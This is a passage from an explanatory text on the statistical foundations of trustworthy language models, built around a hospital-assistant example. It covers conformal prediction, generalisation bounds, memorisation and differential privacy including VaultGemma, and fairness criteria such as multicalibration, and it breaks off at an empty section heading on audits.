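In general, for $n$ calibration questions and a permitted failure rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score with rank $\lceil(1-\alpha)(n+1)\rceil$. As *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) sets out, the guarantee is

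$$1-\alpha\;\le\;P(\text{the list contains the right answer})\;\le\;1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1},$$

where the upper limit assumes that no two scores are equal. The proof needs only exchangeability, which means that the new question could have come at any place in the sequence with equal probability. The score of its right answer is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 among all the scores, and in 900 of these cases it is within the threshold.

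The guarantee holds even for a poor model, but Huang (2026) notes in *Foundations of Reliable Inference* that the lists then tend to be uninformative. A list of every possible dose, for example, always includes the right one but doesn't help anyone choose. The guarantee is also an average over all questions, so the lists could be right 90% of the time overall and still miss the right dose for every patient with failing kidneys. Lists with a single dose may also be right less than 90% of the time. If half the lists have one dose and all the misses occur among these, 20% of the single doses are wrong. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples. With 999 calibration questions, the true figure for one sample typically differs from 90% by about one percentage point. Huang describes stricter methods that keep the risk below a limit for, say, 80% of calibration samples, but the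 lists are longer.

Exchangeability fails when the hospital opens a new ward, and it can also fail when the patients and the model's training stay the same but the settings used to run the model change. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) tested eight small models, varying only the temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most likely answers, and the precision of the stored weights. On a difficult multiple-choice benchmark with a target of 90%, the lists contained the right answer 90.2% of the time when the settings matched those used for calibration. When the settings differed, this fell to 63.9% on average and 50.8% in the worst case. The effect varied between models and benchmarks, and some lists became longer than necessary instead. The hospital could calibrate under every setting it might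 use and keep the highest threshold, which restores the guarantee but lengthens the lists.

For free text, a related method splits an answer into claims, scores each for the risk that it is false, and deletes those above a threshold. This can make medical advice dangerous even if every remaining claim is true. For example, the method might delete "halve the dose if the kidneys are failing" because its score is slightly above the threshold.

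### Generalisation bounds for language models

Conformal prediction treats the model as a black box. A theory of learning should do more and bound a model's error on new data from its training alone. Newer bounds replace the VC dimension in the classical bound with a smaller measure of complexity, and some are now non-vacuous, meaning they guarantee a lower error than random guessing.

For the original training on text, the improvement is still small. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts a model's active features instead of its weights. For GPT-2 Small, it proves that the loss is at most 14.84 bits per token. Random guessing gives 15.62, and the measured loss is 7.37. This means the model typically gives the right token a 1 in 165 chance, while the proof guarantees only 1 in 29,000. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, random guessing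 gives 17.97 and the measured loss is 6.43.

Fine-tuning allows much tighter bounds because it changes a model that already exists, and only the change counts. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, study models with billions of weights that learn from automatically checked answers. If the change to the weights fits into $C$ bits and training uses $m$ questions, then with probability $1-\delta$ the accuracy on new questions falls short of the training accuracy by at most about

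$$\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+2\ln C+\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

provided that the model answers each training question many times. For a change of 100 bits, 10,000 questions and $\delta=5\%$, the shortfall is at most 6.4 percentage points. For an ordinary change of 16 million bits, the formula gives a shortfall of more than 2,000 points, which is meaningless.

Zhu and colleagues therefore compress the change. They train a strong model in the usual way, then teach its skills to a copy in which as little as one number can vary. The copies kept 84–97% of the strong models' accuracy. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above that of the model before fine-tuning and within 6–11% of the measured accuracy. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) takes a similar approach to choosing a model's instructions, which have far fewer possible versions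 than its weights.

These are the first bounds for large language models that are tight enough for a developer to take seriously, but they still do not improve on the pharmacist's test. Zhu and colleagues' result for separate test data implies that the penalty for complexity disappears when the questions played no part in training. With 3,000 such questions, the margin is about 2 percentage points, and the hospital doesn't have to compress anything. The bounds are useful mainly when there are too few examples to set some aside for testing.

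### When the hospital assistant should abstain

The theorem about rare facts applies to questions such as which dose a particular patient received last spring. That fact appears once in the hospital's records and perhaps never in the training data, so the assistant should look it up and abstain if it finds nothing. The theorem gives no reason to expect errors on standard doses, which appear in many textbooks and guidelines.

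For other dose questions, the hospital can choose the threshold $t$ from the harm that an error does. If one wrong dose is as bad as 99 right ones are good, the penalty is 99 and $t$ is 0.99. Suppose that out of 1,000 questions the assistant is 99.5% sure of its answer to 800, 90% sure for 150 and 40% sure for 50, and that these figures are accurate. The last three columns show the total score for different penalties:

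| Policy | Wrong doses | Sent to a pharmacist | No penalty | Penalty 3 | Penalty 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 49 | 0 | 951 | 804 | −3,900 |
| Answer above 75% | 19 | 50 | 931 | 874 | −950 |
| Answer above 99% | 4 | 200 | 796 | 784 | 400 |

A benchmark with no penalty for wrong answers would rank the most dangerous policy first. The strictest policy prevents 45 of the 49 errors but leaves one question in five for a pharmacist to answer.

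The calculation depends on the assistant being well calibrated. If it is right in only 97% of the cases where it is 99.5% sure, the strictest policy lets through 24 wrong doses instead of 4, and its score falls to −1,600. So the pharmacist has to check a sample of the answers the assistant gave. By the rule of three, 300 correct answers in a row would put the error rate among given answers below 1%. But even if the true rate is 0.5%, the chance of such a run is only 22%, so the hospital should plan for a larger sample that allows for a few errors.

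Confidence is also a poor guide when a question is incomplete. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models gave 471 answers to questions that lacked necessary context, and only 27 of these answers mentioned the gap or stated an assumption. An assistant asked about a dose without a kidney value may answer with high confidence as if the patient's kidneys were healthy, without saying so. A short conventional program can prevent this by blocking such questions until the doctor enters the value.

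## Can privacy be guaranteed at a price worth paying?

Of safety, security, privacy and fairness, only privacy already has a theoretical guarantee that works for models of any size. That guarantee, differential privacy, limits how much any one record in the training data can change the trained model. Following the example of cryptography, developers alter the training procedure so that they can prove the guarantee without having to understand the finished network. This change makes the model less accurate.

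### How much language models memorise

A language model has memorised a passage if training on it made the model much more likely to produce it. The usual test is to give the model 50 tokens from a training document and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. But a model can pass this test without having memorised the passage if the text is predictable. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares training passages with similar ones written after the training cutoff, which the model cannot have memorised.

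In one test, OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, was tested on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 new ones. With continuations of only 10 tokens, it reproduced 7.54% of the training passages but also about 1.8% of the new ones, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was due to predictable text. With 50 tokens, it reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and one new passage, which turned out to contain text from the training data. Other estimates of memorisation range from 0.1% to 10% of training sequences, depending on the model, the data and the method, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026).

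Memorisation increases with the size of the model and with repetition in the training data, as *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises. Popular books are an extreme case. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered thousands of words of the first Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from each of four commercial models. The longest continuous passage, from Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 9,070 words. Cooper and colleagues found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but an attacker making 100,000 attempts per passage would extract only 12.3% of the book. The model generates the least likely memorised passages with a probability of about $10^{-21}$ per attempt, which is too low for any attacker to extract them by repeated attempts.

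Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with a billion weights could therefore store 3.6 billion bits, a tiny fraction of the web. But 100,000 hospital notes of 2,000 characters each, compressed to 2 bits per character, take up only 0.4 billion bits. This may help explain why the fine-tuned medical model that Ronaghi and colleagues studied reproduced patients' notes so readily.

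A model can also reveal something about a patient without having memorised it. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested a model trained on coded hospital records. Given only demographic details, the model never assigned a sensitive diagnosis a probability above 30%. Given the first 50 codes of a patient's record, it exceeded 30% for mental illness in 202 cases and was right in 72% of them. Some such predictions are ordinary medical reasoning, such as suspecting HIV from a very low count of certain immune cells. Others are suspicious, such as a prediction of alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old whose prompt mentioned little more than falls and a short emergency visit. To judge the privacy risk, we need to know whether the model would have made the same prediction without that patient's record in its training data.

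### Why accuracy can require memorising

Vitaly Feldman gave a theoretical reason why developers cannot simply train models not to memorise. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), he argued that the most accurate training procedures must memorise labels when the data contain many rare kinds of case. A procedure memorises an example's label if the resulting model predicts that label, but a model trained without the example probably would not.

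Suppose the hospital trains a model on 100,000 notes to predict diagnoses, and there are 1,000 rare conditions that each affect one patient in 100,000. About 37% of these conditions will appear exactly once in the notes. A model that ignores cases it has seen only once will misdiagnose the next patient with any of them, which adds about 0.37 percentage points to its error rate. It cannot memorise only the useful cases, because a strange note may describe a condition that will return or contain a mistake that won't, and *SoK* (2023) points out that the two are indistinguishable during training. Memorising a mistake barely reduces accuracy, since similar cases are rare, so the most accurate procedure memorises both.

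*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) adds that memorising rare cases can help a model handle new combinations of them. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets. The theory also concerns labels, not text. A model can learn from one patient which symptoms indicate a rare disease without being able to recite the patient's note. However, that patient's record still changes the model's answers, and differential privacy limits how much any one record can do so.

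### What differential privacy promises

Let $A$ be a training procedure that makes random choices, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for all such pairs and every set $O$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[A(D)\in O]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in O]+\delta .$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means the record hardly affects which model results from training. The second number, $\delta$, is a small allowance for outcomes that break this limit.

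For $\varepsilon=2$, adding or removing a record changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^2\approx7.4$, if we ignore $\delta$. Suppose that an observer gives even odds that the hospital used a certain patient's record. By Bayes' rule, examining the model can raise those odds to at most 7.4 to 1, which is a certainty of

$$\frac{e^{2}}{1+e^{2}}\approx 88\%.$$

With $\varepsilon=2$, an observer who starts out 0.1% sure that a person's data was used in training can become at most 0.7% sure. With $\varepsilon=8$, an observer who starts at 50% can reach 99.97%. A large $\varepsilon$ therefore guarantees very little, although actual attacks may fall well short of the limit.

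The limit holds for every method of attack, however much the observer already knows. Nothing anyone later does with the model can weaken it, provided they do not use the original data again, a property that *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls post-processing invariance. But the limit covers only training, so a hidden instruction can still make the assistant leak a record it is reading at the time.

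### Private gradient descent

The standard method changes ordinary gradient descent in three ways. It limits each example's influence, adds noise, and keeps an account of the privacy lost. McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, describe a general version:

1. Draw a random batch of training examples.
2. For each example separately, calculate the gradient, which is the list of changes to the weights that would lower the loss on that example fastest.
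3. Clip each gradient. If its length is above a limit, such as 1, shrink it to that length. The gradient (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8).
4. Average the clipped gradients and add random noise from a normal distribution to every number in the result.
5. Use this noisy average to update the weights, and repeat.

After clipping, one example can change the sum of the gradients by at most 1, and the noise is large enough to hide a change of that size, though each step still reveals a little. The simplest way to bound the total privacy loss is to add up the losses from each step, so 100 steps with $\varepsilon=0.02$ each give a total of at most 2. Better accounting programs compute a smaller bound, partly because any one example is missing from most batches.

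Large batches make the noise tolerable. Google trained VaultGemma, a model with about a billion weights, using noise with a standard deviation of 0.61 times the clipping limit and batches of about 518,000 examples. If the limit is 1, the noise in the average gradient has a length of about $\sqrt{10^9}\times0.61/518{,}000\approx0.04$. In a batch of 1,000 examples, the same noise would have a length of about 19, while the average gradient can be no longer than 1.

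### One patient, ten documents

The definition protects one record, but a patient's story may appear in a referral letter, several ward notes and a discharge summary. To compare a dataset that contains ten such documents with one that contains none, we have to apply the inequality ten times, removing one document each time. The factor becomes $(e^{\varepsilon})^{10}=e^{10\varepsilon}$:

| Documents about the patient | Total $\varepsilon$ | Highest certainty from even odds |
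|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 2 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 3 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 20 | 99.9999998% |

The allowance $\delta$ grows too, from VaultGemma's value of about $10^{-10}$ for one document to almost 1% for ten. To bring the limit for this patient back to 88%, the hospital would need $\varepsilon=0.2$ per document, which requires more noise or more data.

### VaultGemma

Google released VaultGemma in September 2025 as the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. According to the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), Google trained it on the same 13 trillion tokens of mostly English text as the earlier Gemma 2. The guarantee is $\varepsilon\le2$ and $\delta\le1.1\times10^{-10}$ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. A sequence can be part of a long document or contain several short ones. The developers sampled some documents up to seven times, and each copy counts as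 a separate sequence. For a short text that appears in seven sequences, the bound on the total $\varepsilon$ is therefore 14.

The report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of similar size, and with GPT-2 from 2019, which has 1.5 billion weights. The scores are percentages:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
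| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |

In Google's announcement, Sinha and McKenna (2025) put the gap at roughly five years of progress. This estimate is slightly generous, since GPT-2 scores higher on three of the six benchmarks used to test both models. The largest loss relative to Gemma 3 is in general knowledge, which depends most on individual facts.

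The developers also ran the usual 50-token memorisation test on about a million training samples. They found no match, even when they allowed 10% of the text to differ. The non-private Gemma models all showed some memorisation in the same test.

A theorem provides the privacy guarantee, but McKenna and colleagues had used experiments to work out how best to use a given amount of computing power. They trained models of 4.5 million to 778 million weights with 18 levels of noise, and fitted a function that predicts the loss from the model's size, the number of steps and the ratio of noise to batch size. They found that private training needs much smaller models and far more data. With $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million weights, compared with 10 billion for ordinary training. Beyond a certain point, more computing power hardly helps without more people's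 data or a larger $\varepsilon$. VaultGemma processed about 53,000 tokens per weight, compared with the 20 usually recommended for non-private models, and its final loss was within 1% of the prediction.

### What later tests found

*Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (Diwan, Wang and Alabi, 2026) tested VaultGemma on passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, while the non-private Gemma 2 2B completed 10.9%. This is consistent with VaultGemma's privacy guarantee, which is weak for repeated text. Diwan and colleagues had no access to VaultGemma's training data and did not compare the results with unseen text, so some of the matches may be predictable phrases rather than memorized text. But one match was the second half of a long string of random-looking characters,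 which no model could guess without having seen it.

Private training also leads to more false answers. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim. On science topics, 39.5% of the claims made by VaultGemma, which was trained privately, were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although its training ended before those articles existed. Private training spreads probability over more possible next words, so a model that has failed to learn a fact tends to state a wrong one instead of leaving it out.

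Ramesh and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, on articles about recent AI products. Its share of correct claims about them was 32.9% before fine-tuning, 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after private fine-tuning with $\varepsilon=8$. The model's existing knowledge was largely unaffected. In a smaller experiment with invented facts, GPT-2 learned none of them at $\varepsilon\le13$, even when each appeared 60 times in every pass through the data. Larger datasets would allow the same protection with less noise.

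Private fine-tuning is already possible for larger models. *JAX-Privacy* (2026) reports that Google has used it internally on models with several billion weights. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) applies private training to learning from rewards on a model with 1.5 billion weights, but warns that its guarantee protects individual prompts rather than individual people.

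### Sequences, people and secrets

Critics of using the sequence as the privacy unit have a good case, because people want protection for themselves, not for 1,024 tokens. A developer can instead protect each user as a whole. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes two ways to do this, either keeping only one document per person or allowing several and adjusting the accounting. Sinha and McKenna agree that protecting users is better whenever it is clear which data belong to whom. A hospital's notes are labelled this way, but VaultGemma's web text is not. Protecting users means adding more noise for the same $\varepsilon$, because there are fewer units. For example, 100,000 notes from 10,000 patients count as only 10,000 units.

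Protecting each patient may still leave some secrets exposed. If a daughter's record mentions her mother's Huntington's disease, removing the mother's record does not remove that information. *How to DP-fy Your Data* discusses a proposal to make the secret, rather than the patient, the unit of protection, but someone would first have to find every place where the secret appears.

A related dispute concerns public data. A developer can start from an ordinary model trained on the web and make only the fine-tuning private, which is much cheaper. However, the web also contains private information, such as leaked files and posts about a relative's illness, and the guarantee doesn't cover what the model memorised before fine-tuning. The VaultGemma report warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security. Google's model documentation, *vaultgemma 1b*, suggests starting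 from VaultGemma instead when fine-tuning on sensitive data, for example in healthcare. But VaultGemma accepts only 1,024 tokens of input, too few for most patients' records. Differential privacy also doesn't resolve the problem that people never consented to the use of their posts.

### Who pays for the noise

Noise that hides one record also hides a fact that appears in only one record. A private model therefore loses Feldman's rare conditions first, and its accuracy falls more for small groups of patients than for large ones. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) proves error bounds for a simple type of network, and in these bounds the error due to privacy protection shrinks as a group's share of the data grows. Clipping adds to the problem because groups with longer gradients lose more of their influence.

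The same groups have the most to gain from protection. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found that attackers trying to determine whether a record was in the training data succeed most often on records from the smallest groups. One test in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) measured leakage as a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ and found 1.145 for a minority example and 0.043 for a majority one.

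Better training can reduce the burden. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) discusses an earlier finding that the disparity arises mainly when developers reuse settings chosen for non-private training, and examines whether this holds for both accuracy and other measures. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) raised accuracy for the worst-off class by preventing the clipping limit from falling too low. Neither approach lets a model learn much from a single patient's record while keeping that record private. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) concludes that private training does not by itself make a model's outputs fair.

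### Filtering and deletion

Many developers prefer to remove personal data before training. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open model that finds and masks personal information in text. Filtering takes little computation and leaves the rest of the training unchanged, but it comes with no proof of privacy. A filter that caught 99% of a million names would miss 10,000, and an unusual medical history can identify a patient without any name. Other filters remove whole examples because they are easy to memorise, but the one tested in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* removed minority examples disproportionately and made the model less accurate for those groups.

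Deleting a record after training is harder, because the record's influence remains in the weights. The hospital can retrain without the record, which is affordable for a small fine-tuning run but not for a large model's original training. With private training, deletion matters less, since the model would have been nearly the same without the record.

Removing duplicates is worth doing in any case. Diwan and colleagues note that models almost never memorise a passage that occurs only once, and fewer copies also make the formal guarantee stronger.

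Some institutions are moving away from formal guarantees. On 4 June 2026, the US Secretary of Commerce ordered the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis to protect confidentiality in their publications using only techniques dating back to the early 1970s. In *An American privacy emergency*, Dwork (2026), one of the inventors of differential privacy, publicly protests and predicts less useful statistics, weaker protection or both.

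The hospital can avoid most of the loss of accuracy by not training the assistant on its records. When an authorised doctor asks, the assistant can read a patient's record through the gate and get the exact facts, which private training would have blurred. Fine-tuning is still useful for teaching it the hospital's abbreviations and letter layout. Thousands of patients' notes share these patterns, so the assistant can learn them despite the noise added to protect each patient's notes as a whole.

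## Can fairness be stated as a formula?

Differential privacy is the leading definition of privacy, but researchers have proposed dozens of definitions of fairness. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Possibility of Fairness* that the choice between them depends on people's values and on how they use the algorithm.

Suppose the hospital's assistant flags patients for an early appointment. Patients who need an interpreter often reach the hospital late, when they are already seriously ill, so half of them are urgent cases. Among the other patients, only a fifth are. For 1,000 patients in each group, the results might be:

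| | Need an interpreter | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent cases | 500 | 200 |
| Urgent and flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Not urgent but flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Selection rate (share flagged) | 50% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value, PPV (share of flags that are right) | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate, FNR (share of urgent cases missed) | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate, FPR (share of non-urgent cases flagged) | 20% | 5% |

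Statistical parity requires equal selection rates across groups, predictive parity requires equal predictive values, and error rate balance requires equal false positive and false negative rates. The assistant satisfies only predictive parity. A non-urgent patient who needs an interpreter is four times as likely to get an early appointment as one who does not. This benefits patients who need an interpreter, but the same disparity would be a serious injustice if a court used such flags to detain people.

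Statistical parity would be a poor goal for this hospital. If the assistant flagged 20% of both groups, it would miss at least 300 of the 500 urgent patients who need an interpreter. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers statistical parity better suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may require equal proportions.

Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2011, compares people instead of groups. It requires that

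$$D\big(f(x),f(x')\big)\le d(x,x')\quad\text{for all patients } x,x',$$

where $d$ measures how much two patients differ in ways that matter for the decision, and $D$ measures how differently the assistant treats them. This is a stability condition with a Lipschitz constant of 1. It protects every patient, but somebody has to choose $d$. Doctors may disagree, for example, about whether two patients with the same blood values are alike if one of them lives alone.

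### Why the group criteria conflict

In a group with a share $p$ of urgent cases (the base rate), correct flags make up $p(1-\text{FNR})$ of all patients and false flags make up $(1-p)\,\text{FPR}$. The ratio of false to correct flags is also $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's identity:

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

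With a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2, the false positive rate is $1\times0.25\times0.8=20\%$ at a base rate of 50% and $0.25\times0.25\times0.8=5\%$ at a base rate of 20%. The hospital can equalise these rates only by changing the PPV or FNR for at least one group. To reduce the 20% to 5% at the same PPV, the assistant would have to miss 80% of the urgent patients who need an interpreter. If it instead raised the 5% to 20% at the same FNR, only half of its flags for other patients would be right.

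Chouldechova's identity explains a dispute about COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. The program's maker replied that a high-risk label was equally likely to be right for both groups. Chouldechova confirmed both findings in data on 6,150 defendants, in which 51% of black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If predictive values and false negative rates were equal for both groups, this difference in reoffending rates alone would make the false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants.

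Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They require calibration within each group, the same average score $a$ for urgent patients in both groups, and the same average score $b$ for non-urgent patients in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

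$$p=p\,a+(1-p)\,b\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p\,(1-a)=(1-p)\,b.$$

If $a$ is below 1, then $p/(1-p)=b/(1-a)$. The right side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be equal. Otherwise, $a=1$ and $b=0$, which means perfect prediction. The proof doesn't depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to doctors as well as algorithms.

Unequal error rates are not always a sign of discrimination. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) imagine a forecaster who gives one city an 80% chance of rain every day and another city 20%. It then rains on exactly 80% of days in the first city and 20% in the second. The forecasts are as good as anyone could make them, yet on sunny days they are much further off in the first city than in the second.

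### When the conflict disappears

The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. For yes-or-no flags, it also disappears if the system never raises a false alarm, because both false positive rates are then zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that the three conditions can hold approximately only if one of the two exceptions holds approximately. Bell and colleagues reply that the approximation can be loose enough to be useful. If people accept differences of 5 percentage points in predictive value and both error rates, many combinations are possible when the base rates differ by less than 20 points.

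The hospital's base rates differ by 30 points. If its predictive values stay between 77.5% and 82.5% and its false negative rates between 17.5% and 22.5%, the false positive rates must still differ by at least 10 points. A more accurate assistant could meet the 5-point standard. With predictive values of 92% and 88% and false negative rates of 20%, the false positive rates would be 7.0% and 2.7%. The first is still more than twice the second, so a tolerance in percentage points can allow a large relative difference.

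Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for selections of people that satisfied all three criteria within a tolerance. They found such selections at every size they tried in American employment data, but found none in results from a Ukrainian school-leaving exam in German, where the base rates were 27% for rural and 9% for urban students. The search used the known outcomes, so a model that has to predict those outcomes might not find the same selections.

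### Multicalibration

A system can be calibrated for a group and still fail many of its members. If the assistant gave every patient who needs an interpreter a 50% probability of being urgent, it would be perfectly calibrated for that group but useless for finding the urgent cases. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced, prevents this by requiring calibration in a large collection $\mathcal C$ of groups at once. These can overlap, and $\mathcal C$ could contain every sufficiently large group that four recorded attributes can define. Roughly, for every group $S$ in $\mathcal C$ and every score $v$,

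$$\big|\,\mathbb E[\,y-v \mid x\in S,\ f(x)=v\,]\,\big|\le\alpha,$$

where $y$ is 1 for an urgent case and 0 otherwise. The algorithm can start from any model's scores:

1. Search for a group and a narrow range of scores where the average outcome differs from the average score by more than $\alpha$.
2. Shift those scores by the difference. If 40% of the patients over 60 who need an interpreter and have scores near 30% were urgent, add 10 percentage points.
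3. Repeat until no such group remains.

The procedure must end, because shifting a share $q$ of all scores by a gap $\Delta$ lowers the mean squared error on the data used by $q\Delta^2$. If each shift affects at least 1% of patients and corrects a gap of at least 5 percentage points, there can be at most $1/(0.01\times0.05^2)=40{,}000$ shifts. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues ensure that the corrections carry over to new patients by using differential privacy, which prevents the algorithm from relying on the peculiarities of a few records.

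The guarantee needs more data than ordinary calibration. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^3$ examples if the number of groups grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ for calibration alone. For an error of 1%, that is a million examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The upper bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding groups requires little extra data.

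Group size matters much more. The paper weights each group's error by its share of the population, so an $\varepsilon$ of 1% still allows an average error of 50 percentage points in a group that makes up 2% of patients. *Bias Mitigation Across the Healthcare Artificial Intelligence Lifecycle* describes a project that recalibrated two medical risk scores, each with data on more than a million patients, and required at least 5,000 patients per subgroup. Few hospitals have that many, and the noise added to protect privacy during training makes small groups even harder to serve.

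*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta uses multicalibration in hundreds of models. Users give this version only a list of attributes, and it finds the badly calibrated groups. In live tests, it significantly outperformed a standard recalibration method for 24 of 27 models. These results show that multicalibration can improve predictions, but not that it made Meta's decisions fairer.

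Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, tested it on conventional models, not language models, that predict which emergency patients a hospital will admit. They used 160,016 visits to one Boston hospital and 22,222 to another, and repeated each experiment 100 times with different random splits of the data. They measured the average calibration error in groups defined by race or ethnicity and gender together:

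| Method | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.083 | 0.111 |
| Correcting for each attribute separately | 0.074 | 0.086 |
| Correcting for combinations of attributes | 0.065 | 0.080 |

Overall accuracy hardly changed. But the models predict doctors' decisions rather than patients' needs. At the first hospital, doctors admitted 39% of white patients and 14% of Black patients. Age and illness may explain part of this difference, but if doctors wrongly sent some Black patients home, a multicalibrated model would predict those mistakes accurately. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover unfair data.

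### Fairness without a single decision

Multicalibration requires a score and an outcome to compare it with. The hospital's ranking has both, but the same assistant also summarises consultations and drafts letters. These are text with no score to compare with an outcome, so neither multicalibration nor a false positive rate is defined for them.

Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that a general-purpose language model cannot strictly meet these fairness criteria. One reason is that such a model has no defined population in which to compare groups. Developers also cannot hide sensitive attributes from it, because names, dialects and life stories in its training text reveal them. Removing gender might be right for a loan decision but dangerous in medicine, where pregnancy affects which drugs are safe. Individual fairness would need a measure of similarity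 for every possible use.

Anthis and colleagues add that a system built from fair parts can be unfair. In the hospital, one model might write accurate but shorter summaries of consultations held through an interpreter. A second model, fair when all summaries are equally long, might then rate patients with shorter summaries as less urgent.

The paper's title is stronger than its argument. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not develop their claims mathematically, and that a new definition might avoid the difficulties. They recommend evaluating models in specific contexts, which is also the best reply to their argument. The hospital can define urgency, measure the ranking on its own patients and apply multicalibration to the scores, without needing a model that is fair in every use.

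For open-ended answers, *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) proposes a different criterion. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two requests that differ only in the demographic details, and let $H(Y)$ be the conclusions, recommendations, assumptions, supporting information and tone of an answer $Y$. The criterion is

$$P(H(Y)=h\mid x)=P(H(Y)=h\mid x')\quad\text{for every } h.$$

The advice must not depend on the patient's group, though its wording may vary. The paper finds that standard reward training does not enforce this, because two different pieces of advice can earn the same reward. The criterion works only for details that should make no difference, so somebody has to decide which details are medically relevant. Anthis and colleagues also object that changing a few words does not show how a person's situation would differ if they belonged to another group.

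*COFT* (2026) offers a statistical guarantee of this kind. It runs a model on the original request and on a copy that hides the group attribute, then uses conformal prediction to restrict each next token to choices that both versions support. The guarantee assumes exchangeability and applies to each token separately. One wrong word can change a prescription, and a 300-token answer could contain three violations on average if the guarantee allows them in up to 1% of tokens.

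Another approach is to check a model's answers before anyone sees them. Parziale and Palomba (2026), in *Architecting Fairness-Aware LLM Interactions*, built a system of agents that evaluates and revises the answers. In all eight configurations tested, the system eventually produced answers that passed its own checks. This result is early, and such checks can miss the same problems as the model they are checking.

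### Audits of language models

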